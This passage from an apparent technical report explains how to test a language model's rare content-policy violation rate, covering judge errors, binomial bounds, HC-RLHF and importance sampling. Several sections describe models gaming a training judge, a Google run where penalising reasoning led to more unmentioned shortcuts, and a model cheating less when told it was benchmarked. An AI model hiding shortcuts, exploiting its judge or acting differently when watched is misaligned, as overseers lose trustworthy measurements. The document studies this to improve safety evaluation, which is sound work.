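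Rare violations also make kappa hard to interpret. If two judges each flag 10 of 1,000 responses and five of those are the same, they agree on 99% of the responses, but their kappa is only about 0.5. Three judges in *Latent Safety Probes* had an average kappa of 0.835 on one set of 200 responses and 0.436 on another. In a spot check on the second set, only 1.0% of the labels were "unsafe", which may explain part of the difference.

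A developer who sets a limit of 0.001 needs a procedure for settling disputed labels as well as a written content policy. Without that procedure, whether the model meets the limit could depend on which annotators were chosen.

### Correcting the flagged rate

If the judge's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the violation rate. Write f for the flagged rate, c for the catch rate and a for the false-alarm rate. Flags come from caught violations and from false alarms, so

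f = c · p + a · (1 − p).

Solving for p gives

p = (f − a) / (c − a).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the same form, with both error rates estimated from human-labelled responses.

In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) is exactly 0.001. The numerator subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-alarm rate causes a large error in the result. The table keeps the flagged rate at 1.089% and the catch rate at 90%.

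| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected violation rate |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.32% |
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |
| 1.2% | −0.13% |

Estimating the false-alarm rate from 10,000 harmless responses gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, which covers the whole table. The catch rate matters much less. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 1%, raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% lowers the corrected rate only from 0.11% to 0.09%.

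Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate and compare the correction with plain human labelling. When violations are rare and the judge can label unlimited responses, the variance is roughly

a(1 − a) / (m · (c − a)²),

where m is the number of harmless responses that people have labelled to measure the false-alarm rate. For a margin of 0.0005 around the example's violation rate, m would have to be about 190,000. People could obtain the same margin by labelling about 15,000 randomly chosen responses and counting the violations, with no judge at all. By Lee and colleagues' criterion, a judge with a 90% catch rate makes better use of human labels at this violation rate only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.07%.

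Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of violations differs between the human-labelled set and the test set, provided the judge's two error rates are the same in both. A developer can therefore add extra violations to the labelled set to measure the catch rate. Several alternative corrections become biased when the shares differ.

However, it is a strong assumption that the judge's error rates are constant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models relies on this assumption. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the same judge's false-alarm rate was 4.5% for agents without memories and 16.5% for agents with them. Reinforcement learning changes the model at every update, so error rates from the start of training may be badly wrong by the end.

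### Checking the flags with a second review

A more practical remedy is to have a stronger judge or a person check each flag. In the example, that means reviewing 10,890 responses out of a million. If the reviewer makes no errors, this removes the 9,990 false alarms and leaves 900 violations. Dividing 900 by the catch rate gives the correct total of 1,000, and the false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate. In training, a second judge would read only five or six responses in a batch of 512, so it can be a large and expensive model.

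A second judge also makes errors, and they may be the same ones the first judge makes. If it confirms 95% of the real violations and 1% of the false alarms, 90% of the confirmed flags are real. But the false alarms that reach it are the harmless responses that look most like violations. If it confirms 10% of them instead, only 46% of the confirmed flags are real.

Reviewing flags also cannot recover violations that the first judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions for real users. The judge detected about a fifth of the failure patterns that people had found, and in one batch it flagged nothing. As the paper points out, a flagged rate of 0% sets no upper bound on the true rate without human labels. In the running example, 900 confirmed violations imply a true rate of 0.001 if the first judge catches 90% of violations, but 0.0045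 if it catches 20%.

Reading a sample of the passed responses would reveal missed violations only slowly. The 100 missed violations are among 989,110 passed responses, so a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Lowering the first judge's threshold catches more violations but sends more harmless responses to review. A developer can also estimate the catch rate on known violations, although that tests only the kinds already found.

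### Pairwise preferences and absolute labels

A judge's errors depend partly on how its developers trained it. Many harm scores come from pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads two responses and picks the more harmful one. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of picking response A over response B as

σ(C(A) − C(B)),

where C is the harm score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only differences between scores matter. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine where "harmful" begins. Safe RLHF's cost model therefore also learned from absolute labels, which set the boundary at zero.

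Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. When a person compares two safe responses, training raises the score of the slightly less safe one. With enough comparisons, that score may rise above zero, and the judge would then call a safe response harmful. For K responses there are K labels but K(K − 1)/2 possible comparisons. In their worked example, a very safe response has a fixed score of −0.9, and an ordinary safe response is repeatedly judged less safe than it. With five responses and ten comparisons, the ordinary response's optimal score is about +0.1.

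The example shows that the two kinds of training can conflict, but it exaggerates the conflict. It assumes that all ten comparisons involve the same two responses, whereas comparisons with truly harmful responses would pull the ordinary one's score down. It also doesn't allow training to widen the gap by lowering the very safe response's score. Finally, the Safe RLHF training objective, as Pandit and colleagues write it, includes labels for both responses in every comparison, and with that weighting the ordinary response in their example would score −0.45 and count as safe.

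Their alternative is a classifier trained only on absolute labels. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 prompt-response pairs, labelling a response unsafe if it contained information that could assist misuse, whatever the user's intent. The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a response tells a novelist that picking a lock takes a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model scores this response as unsafe, apparently because it mentions lock-picking, while the new classifier scores it as safe.

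For a larger test, they generated responses to 1,000 prompts with the Safe RLHF model. The old cost model passed only 94 of them, and human reviewers judged 86 of those safe. The new classifier passed 786, and reviewers judged 714 of those safe. Reviewers agreed with about 91% of each judge's passes, so the reported agreement doesn't distinguish the two. But the old cost model raised many more false alarms. At least 714 responses were safe, and it passed only 86 safe ones, so it must have flagged at least 628 harmless responses.

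The evidence that the new classifier is accurate is much weaker, because the published human verdicts cover only responses that a judge passed. They don't show how many of the 214 responses the classifier flagged were violations. Even if all 214 were, the classifier missed 72 of 286 violations, or 25%. The same calculation for responses from Pandit and colleagues' own model gives a miss rate of at least 35%.

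The old cost model also did surprisingly badly, flagging 906 of 1,000 responses from a model trained to lower the cost model's scores. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the equivalent figure for Alpaca-7B after Safe RLHF was 9.4%. Different prompts and a mismatched threshold may each account for some of the gap.

On XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, the new classifier's totals were close to the human reviewers', while the old cost model's were far off. Close totals don't show that the classifier and the reviewers agreed on individual responses. The trained models' results don't show whether the new classifier is a better judge either, because Pandit and colleagues changed the judge and the penalty method together.

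In principle, absolute labels still suit a limit on the violation rate better than pairwise scores do, because the rate is an average of absolute labels. Pairwise scores are more useful for ranking harms by severity. But this comparison gives no evidence that switching to absolute labels would make the judge accurate enough for a limit of 0.001.

### What training against a judge does to it

So far, the judge's errors have been treated as fixed. Reinforcement learning makes them worse because it favours responses that earn a high reward and escape the penalty, including violations that raise the main reward and that the judge misses.

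Suppose that before training, 0.09% of responses contain an obvious kind of violation that the judge always flags, and 0.01% contain a subtle kind that it never flags. The violation rate is 0.1% and the catch rate is 90%, as in the running example. Training then cuts the obvious kind to 0.01%, while the subtle kind, which people reward because it seems helpful, grows to 0.19%. The true violation rate has doubled to 0.2%, but the catch rate has fallen to 5%. With false alarms still at 1%, the flagged rate drops from 1.09% to 1.01%. The correction formula, using the old error rates, gives a violation rate of 0.009%, and even a perfect review of the flagged responses finds violations in only 0.01% of all responses, so training appears to have succeeded.

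This could be part of the reason why GPT-4o judged far more of the RePO-trained Alpaca's responses unsafe than the training score did.

Google described a clearer case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a task before answering. A shortcut here is a solution that earns a good grade without properly doing the task. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

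During the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so a monitor that searched for them would have recorded a large improvement. Over the same period, features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80.

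In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The evidence is limited to one small run and one comparison, and shortcuts are not violations of a content policy. The result still supports Google's practice of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who wants to use that reasoning to detect violations should not base the penalty on it.

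Some optimization pressure on the judge's labels of responses is unavoidable, because the penalty depends on them. A developer can keep a second judge out of training and compare the two judges' flagged rates as training proceeds. If the training judge's rate falls while the other's does not, the policy model may be exploiting the training judge. People also need to label fresh responses from the current model, including ones that both judges passed, because both can miss the same violations. *Latent Safety Probes* reports a test in which every pair of judges agreed perfectly, but warns that they may have been making the same errors.

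## How many responses a test of the limit needs

A tester sees only a sample of the responses a model could give, so even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty about the violation rate. Suppose that every label is correct, and that the tester draws n prompts independently from the traffic, takes one response to each and counts the violations. Each response then has probability p of being a violation, where p is the averaged rate.

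### A sample with no violations

The probability that n independent responses contain no violations is (1 − p)^n. If a model at exactly the limit may pass at most 5% of the time (δ = 0.05), n must satisfy

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The tester therefore needs 2,995 responses with no violations. Models further over the limit are less likely to pass. A model with a true violation rate of 0.002 has about a 0.25% chance of passing.

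Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the required sample is roughly 3/ε, a shortcut known as the rule of three. A limit of 1% requires 299 clean responses, and a limit of 0.01% requires 29,956. The 20-response conversation in the earlier example, which needed a rate of about 0.00005 per response, requires about 60,000. Raising the confidence level increases the sample less than lowering the limit does. At a limit of 0.001, moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the sample from about 3,000 to 4,603.

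Generating 2,995 responses takes no more compute than about six training batches of 512. Labelling them is harder. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 30 harmless responses in a sample this size, so someone has to review the flagged responses before counting violations. If the judge also misses a tenth of violations, the required sample rises to about 3,330.

The sample also contains few risky prompts. In the example traffic, they are 1% of prompts but produce four fifths of the violations, so the result depends mainly on about 30 responses. A developer who sets separate limits for risky and ordinary prompts can sample each group separately. Testing a 1% limit on risky prompts takes 299 responses without a violation. That leaves a limit of 0.09% for ordinary prompts, which takes 3,328. The model has to pass both tests, so if each is run at the 5% level, a model that breaks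 either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

### When the sample contains violations

One violation in 2,995 responses does not prove that a model is over the limit. The exact binomial bound, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, gives an upper bound for any count. After x violations in n responses, the bound is the rate p̄ that solves

Σ C(n, k) · p̄^k · (1 − p̄)^(n−k) = δ, summing over k from 0 to x.

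The left side is the probability that a model with rate p̄ would produce x or fewer violations. With x = 0, it reduces to the formula for a clean sample. With one violation in 2,995 responses, p̄ is about 0.0016, so the tester cannot claim that the rate is below 0.001.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the two-sided version of this bound, which splits the permitted error equally between the lower and upper ends of the interval. Under that version, a sample with no violations needs 3,688 responses to bring the upper end of a 95% interval down to 0.001. The one-sided version suits a violation limit better, because only a rate above the limit matters.

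A tester can allow for some violations by planning a larger sample. The table shows the sample size required for a limit of 0.001 at 95% confidence, and the chance of passing for models with three different true violation rates.

| Violations allowed | Responses needed | Passes if true rate is 0.0005 | Passes if true rate is 0.0002 | Passes if true rate is 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 55% | 74% |
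| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 46% | 93% | 99% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The zero-violation test needs the fewest responses, but it is also the most likely to fail a model that is under the limit. A model with half the permitted violation rate fails it 78% of the time. A test that such a model would pass at least 80% of the time needs about 19,440 responses, more than six times as many. The alternative is to train the model well below the limit. A model at a tenth of the limit has a 92% chance of passing even the test that allows only one violation.

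The tester has to choose a row before seeing any results, because switching to the next row after a failure weakens the test. Suppose a model has one violation in the first 2,995 responses, and the tester extends the sample to 4,742 to try to meet the second row. A model at exactly the limit now has two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing is 7.6%. If the tester is willing to continue through the third and fourth rows, that probability rises to about 11%.

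### Several responses to the same prompt

Good test prompts are often scarce, so a tester may take several responses to each, but responses to the same prompt are not independent draws from the traffic. If a prompt is safe, all its responses are likely to be clean, and a small set of prompts may include no risky ones.

The example traffic has an average violation rate of 0.000998, so the model should pass a test of about 3,000 responses only 5% of the time. The next table keeps the number of responses at 3,000 and varies the number of prompts.

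| Prompts | Responses to each | Chance of no violations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 5% |
| 300 | 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 100 | 41% |

Putting 3,000 into the binomial formula would give the same upper bound in all three cases, but that bound would be justified only in the first. Prompts that share a template or come from the same conversation cause a milder form of this problem.

The tester can keep the extra responses and still have a valid test by counting failed prompts, where a prompt fails if any of its responses is a violation. The proportion of prompts that fail is at least as high as the violation rate p, so an upper bound on that proportion is also an upper bound on p. The extra responses make the test stricter, but the tester still needs 2,995 independently drawn prompts.

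### Testing many checkpoints

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, saved copies of the model, and a developer might test each one and release any that passes. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have rates just above the limit, and the developer tests each on fresh responses at δ = 0.05. The probability that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. Each checkpoint must then pass at δ = 0.0025, which requires 5,989 clean responses per checkpoint, or nearly 120,000 for all 20. If the developer reuses the same prompts for every checkpoint, false passes tend to coincide, so the 64% chance of at least one false pass falls, but the corrected test remains valid.

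The correction also makes the test much harder for good models to pass. A checkpoint with a violation rate of half the limit has only a 5% chance of producing 5,989 clean responses. It is far more efficient to choose one checkpoint using other data and then test only that checkpoint on 2,995 fresh responses. Bias in the choice does not invalidate the test, because the final sample played no part in choosing the checkpoint.

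If the chosen checkpoint fails, training it further and testing again counts as another attempt, which needs its own share of δ. One scheme allots 2.5% to the first attempt, 1.25% to the second and half the previous share to each later one, so that the total never exceeds 5%. The zero-violation test then needs 3,688 responses on the first attempt, 4,380 on the second and 5,073 on the third, with about 693 more for each further attempt. Each attempt also needs new prompts, because the old ones no longer represent the traffic if the developer has studied the failures and trained on similar cases.

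### HC-RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues built this separation between choosing and testing into a reinforcement learning method called High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF). It follows the Seldonian framework, which Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2019. The user gives a Seldonian algorithm a definition of unacceptable behaviour and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must keep the probability of returning an unacceptable model at or below δ, and it may return no model.

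The method begins by dividing the prompts into a training set and a smaller safety set, which it does not touch until the end. It then trains the policy model to be helpful while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its harm score below a threshold τ:

mean(C) + K · sd(C) ≤ τ.

Here C is the learned harm score from Safe RLHF, sd is its standard deviation and K is a safety factor. The extra term is necessary because training consults the same prompts at every update, so a model can come to look safer on them than it is. Chittepu and colleagues set

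K = 4 · t / √B + 2 · t / √n,

where B is the batch size, n is the size of the safety set and t comes from Student's t distribution. They used δ = 0.1, a safety set of 4,000 and four processors that each handled 32 responses at a time. With B = 128, K is about 0.5, so the mean has to stay half a standard deviation below the threshold.

When training ends, the model answers the prompts in the safety set. The method scores its answers and calculates an upper bound on the mean harm score,

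mean(C) + t · sd(C) / √n.

If the bound is at or below the threshold, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the original model or collect more data. With 4,000 answers, this final margin is about 0.02 standard deviations, roughly 1/25 of the margin used in training, so a model that has met the training constraint should pass easily.

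The experiments used three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF and with the models before reinforcement learning. By the learned harm score, 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses were safe. When both methods' responses were safe by that score, HC-RLHF's had the higher learned helpfulness score 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5.

A GPT-4-family judge gave a less one-sided result. On 100 unseen prompts, it rated the Llama model trained with HC-RLHF more helpful than the one trained with Safe RLHF in 55 cases and less helpful in 30. It rated the HC-RLHF model more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. If the two models were equally harmless, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence that the HC-RLHF model is more harmless is weak.

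To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times with the smallest model, each time on 1,000 resampled training examples. On a large held-out set, none of the returned models had a mean harm score above zero. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would give a 95% upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just under the guaranteed maximum of 10%. Because every candidate passed the final safety test, the experiment supports the pessimistic training constraint but gives little evidence about whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

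A further experiment with Llama-3.2-3B ran each method once at each of five thresholds, from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the first three and missed −9 and −12.

None of these thresholds is a violation rate. In models that met the constraint on the mean, 97% to 99% of responses scored as safe, and the remaining 1% to 3% is 10 to 30 times a limit of 0.001. A mean below zero also has no fixed interpretation, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their harm score only on pairwise comparisons, without the absolute labels that give zero a clearer meaning in Safe RLHF.

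### Why the t-test fails for rare violations

If a developer replaces the harm score with the 0/1 label v, the t-test gives an upper bound of zero after any sample without violations, however small. The exact upper bound after 100 responses without violations is 2.95%. The t-test assumes that the sample mean is roughly normally distributed, but the mean of a few thousand labels that are nearly all zero is not.

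The problem shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With Chittepu and colleagues' settings of 4,000 responses and δ = 0.1, a t-test against a limit of 0.001 would pass any model with two or fewer violations. A model exactly at the limit produces two or fewer about 24% of the time, more than double the intended 10%. The exact test allows at most one violation, so the same model passes it 9% of the time.

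Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no assumption about normality. For labels between 0 and 1, its upper bound is

mean + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

This bound is valid but very loose for rare events, because it allows for the largest variance that labels between 0 and 1 could have. At 95% confidence, it takes about 1.5 million responses with no violations to bring the bound down to 0.001. The exact binomial bound reaches 0.001 with 2,995 such responses, so it is the natural replacement in the last step.

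### Accepting a model or leaving it unresolved

HC-RLHF limits how often an unsafe model passes but makes no promise to a safe one. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, describe a test that does both. Their setting is a general Markov decision process in which the total cost of an episode may exceed a budget with at most a stated probability. After training, their algorithm runs the candidate on fresh episodes and measures the share q̂ that go over budget. It accepts the candidate only if

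q̂ + ρ/2 ≤ ε,

where ρ is a margin that the user chooses. Otherwise it returns "UNRESOLVED", which does not mean that the candidate is unsafe.

For one constraint, the test uses 2 ln(2/ζ) / ρ² fresh episodes, where ζ is the permitted probability of error. With probability at least 1 − ζ, it accepts a candidate whose true rate is at or below ε − ρ and rejects one whose true rate is above the limit ε. It may accept or reject a candidate whose true rate is between ε − ρ and ε.

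The formula is impractical at ε = 0.001. The test cannot accept any model unless ρ is at most 0.002, and even then it needs about 1.84 million episodes without a violation for 95% confidence. To guarantee acceptance of a model whose violation rate is half the limit, ρ has to be 0.0005, which takes about 29.5 million episodes. An exact binomial test that allows up to 22 violations in about 31,400 responses passes such a model 95% of the time and passes a model at the limit 5% of the time. A third verdict, for undecided cases, is still useful with this smaller test. A developer could treat a model as over the limit only when a lower confidence bound exceeds 0.001, and collect more evidence under a plan fixed in advance when the limit lies between the lower and upper bounds.

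Lu and Yi's main contribution is a method for testing many candidates. For systems with few states, they estimate how often each action leads to each next state. They then work backwards from the end of an episode, calculating an upper bound on the probability of going over budget from each state with each amount of budget left. This table of bounds is the "Bellman distributional certificate". The same samples give valid bounds for every candidate in the class at once, including one chosen after looking at the data, so the bounds need no correction for the number of candidates.

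The algorithm was tested on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the limit on the probability of excessive overload was 15%. With 1,500 samples for each combination of state and action, it returned a solution in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best available solution in all 60. The required sample grows with the number of states. A language model would have a state for every possible text, so the table cannot be built for it, but the final test on fresh samples does not have this restriction.

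### Bounds for a single prompt

The binomial test can also bound p(x) for a single prompt if the tester samples many responses to it. Nazeri and colleagues start from the problem that a sample of feasible size from a well-trained model usually contains no violations, so the lower bound is zero. The tester learns that the rate is below some upper bound but not whether violations are possible.

Their alternative uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. All possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which each branch adds one token, and the probability of a partial response is the product of the probabilities along its path. The algorithm repeatedly extends partial responses, favouring those that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful text. When a classifier marks a partial response as harmful, the algorithm stops extending it and adds its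 probability to a running total. This total is a lower bound on the true rate because it includes only the harmful responses that the algorithm has found. If the search misses many harmful responses, the bound is weaker but still valid.

Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-3B how to rob a bank and allowed each method 1,000 tokens. At one sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), ordinary sampling produced no harmful responses, which placed the rate of harmful responses between 0 and 10%. The tree search proved that the rate was at least 0.0000013. That is about 1/750 of the 0.001 limit, so it leaves open whether the prompt meets the limit. A lower bound above 0.001 would show that the model breaks the limit, but no lower bound can show that the model meets it.

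The method also assumes that once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows. Several of the experiments used lists of forbidden terms, which fit this assumption. A content policy that applies to the response as a whole may not fit it, because a response can quote abuse and then explain what is wrong with it.

In principle, a tree search can also produce an upper bound, by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses and subtracting the sum from 1. *BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also explores a model's possible outputs systematically to obtain bounds with no sampling error. To prove a rate below 0.001, the search would have to find harmless responses that together account for more than 99.9% of the probability. That may be feasible for a one-word answer, but a long answer has so many possible wordings that each has only a tiny share of the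 probability.

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict how many responses a model will give to a single prompt before the first unsafe one. They use survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. For a prompt whose violation rate is exactly at the limit, the first violation takes 1,000 responses on average, but there is about a 5% chance that it comes within the first 51. Such predictions could help a tester choose which prompts to sample most, but they don't replace counting violations over traffic.

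### When use differs from the test

All the calculations for the averaged limit assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model receives in use. Chittepu and colleagues state this assumption for HC-RLHF and note that harmful prompts may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Confidence levels do not account for such changes. In the example traffic, if the share of risky prompts rises from 1% to 2%, the violation rate becomes 0.0018, however large the original sample was.

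A sample of single prompts doesn't include users who respond to a refusal by rewording the request, adding a false justification or building up to it over several turns. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, therefore calculate statistical bounds on the risk over whole conversations. By the same binomial rule, 2,995 conversations without a violation support a limit of one in a thousand per conversation. But the tester has to specify how the simulated user chooses each message, and the bound applies only to users who behave that way, not to more persistent or inventive ones.

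A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often say they are being evaluated and speculate about the test's purpose.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters to the count only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. The post describes its findings as very tentative, and they concern a single artificial task. If violations of a content policy fell by the same factor of about five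 during testing, a model with a measured rate of 0.0005 would have a rate of about 0.0024 in use.

Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction when they compared how AI agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted the rate substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted the rate substantially in the other. This may explain the drop in cheating, since the added line also hinted at the purpose of the test. A test can therefore overstate or understate a violation rate, and no general factor can correct it.

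Testing on real conversations avoids part of the problem. For its GPT-5.6 Sol forecast, OpenAI had the model write new final responses to past ChatGPT conversations, which gave it fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario would. The developer can also repeat the count after release. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed test sets, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment. On a service that gives a million responses a day, 2,995 randomly chosen responses are 0.3% of one day's output. The sample reflects that day's prompts and persistent users, but not jailbreaks that appear later.

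## Estimating rare violations with fewer samples

Counting violations in a random sample is wasteful because almost every response that a tester generates and labels is harmless. For n responses and a small violation rate p, the relative error of the estimate (its standard error divided by p) is about

1 / √(np).

The precision of the estimate depends on the expected number of violations, np. At the limit of 0.001, a sample of 3,000 responses contains three violations on average, and the relative error is 58%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 violations, which means about 100,000 responses at a rate of 0.001 and a million at 0.0001. A pass-or-fail test needs only 2,995 responses if none of them are violations, but a developer needs far more to tell whether the last few updates raised the rate from 0.001 to 0.0015.

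### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a second model, the proposal, that breaks the content policy much more often than the policy model does, and then corrects for the exaggeration. If the proposal q gives k responses y₁, …, y_k to a prompt x, the estimate of the per-prompt violation rate is

p̂(x) = (1/k) · Σ w(y_i) · v(x, y_i), with w(y) = π(y|x) / q(y|x).

The weight w is the likelihood ratio π/q, so a response that the proposal produces 500 times as often as the policy model counts 1/500 as much. The weights exactly cancel this oversampling on average, because summing q · (π/q) · v over all responses gives the sum of π · v, which is p(x).

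Suppose responses to a prompt come in three kinds, and the policy model's violation rate is 0.001. The table gives the probability of each kind under the policy model and under two proposals, with the resulting weights.

| | Violation A | Violation B | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy model | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 0.999 |
| Balanced proposal | 0.4 (weight 0.002) | 0.1 (weight 0.002) | 0.5 (weight 2.0) |
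| Lopsided proposal | 0.499 (weight 0.0016) | 0.001 (weight 0.2) | 0.5 (weight 2.0) |

About 50 of 100 responses from the balanced proposal are violations. Each violation has a weight of 0.002, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100 = 0.001, with a relative error of 10%. Plain sampling would need 100,000 responses for the same precision.

The lopsided proposal breaks the content policy just as often but rarely in way B. About 90% of samples of 100 responses contain no B. In those samples, the estimate is around 0.0008 with an apparent relative error of 10%, and there is no sign that a fifth of the violations are missing. In the remaining samples, a single B response adds 0.002 and more than triples the estimate. The estimate is still correct on average, but its true relative error is 63%. If the proposal could never produce B, the estimate would converge to 0.0008 as the sample grew.

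A proposal therefore has to be able to produce every violation that the policy model can produce, and in roughly the same proportions, so that their weights are nearly equal. The ideal proposal is the policy model's distribution restricted to violations. Every response would then be a violation with a weight of exactly p(x), so one response would be enough to determine p(x). Nobody can sample from this distribution efficiently, so practical proposals approximate it. Angell and colleagues found that pushing a proposal further towards harmful text yields more violations but also widens the mismatch with the policy model and raises the variance.

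Drawing a share α of the responses from the policy model itself protects against a bad proposal. If all the weights are computed against the mixture, none can exceed 1/α. With α at one half, even a very bad proposal requires at most about twice as many responses as plain sampling.

Importance sampling does not reduce the judge's false alarms, and it can increase their effect on the estimate. Under the balanced proposal in the example, a harmless response has a weight of about 2, a thousand times that of a violation. One false alarm in a sample of 100 would therefore add about 0.02 to the estimate, or 20 times the limit. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 40% of such samples would contain at least one. It is therefore worth having a person check flagged responses with large weights before including them in the estimate.

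### One answer against 10,000

Angell and colleagues observed the sharp rise in Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answers under repeated sampling in an experiment on five small open models. They took their 313 questions from StrongREJECT, a public test set, and used no jailbreaks. For each question, they first generated one greedy answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers at random. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

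| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged by their greedy answers. With repeated sampling, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen at first, but to more questions than Qwen after about 1,000 samples per question. A safety ranking based on a few answers per prompt can therefore reverse for users who ask the same question many times.

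The right-hand column counts questions that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000, which can include questions below a per-prompt limit of 0.001. A question with a rate of 0.0001 has a 63% chance of being counted. The judge's false alarms can also inflate the column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of safe questions. The false-alarm rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, at most about 2 in 100,000 if the false alarms were spread evenly over the questions. But plain refusals are easy to judge, and if Llama gave more borderline answers, false alarms may account for part of its 74.0%.

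Angell and colleagues then tested whether importance sampling could estimate the per-question rates from fewer samples. They chose one proposal for each model using a tenth of the questions, then drew 1,000 answers per question from it. The resulting estimates generally agreed with the rates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around 0.0001. At that rate, 500 ordinary answers have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

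They repeated the comparison on sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and hallucination (invented facts), with 20 harmless but leading questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

The evidence is weaker near and below the limit because the rates used for comparison are uncertain. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give a rate of 0.001, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The comparison also left out questions that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts. For one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method estimated Phi-4's rate at 5 × 10⁻¹², which is too low for any feasible sample to confirm.

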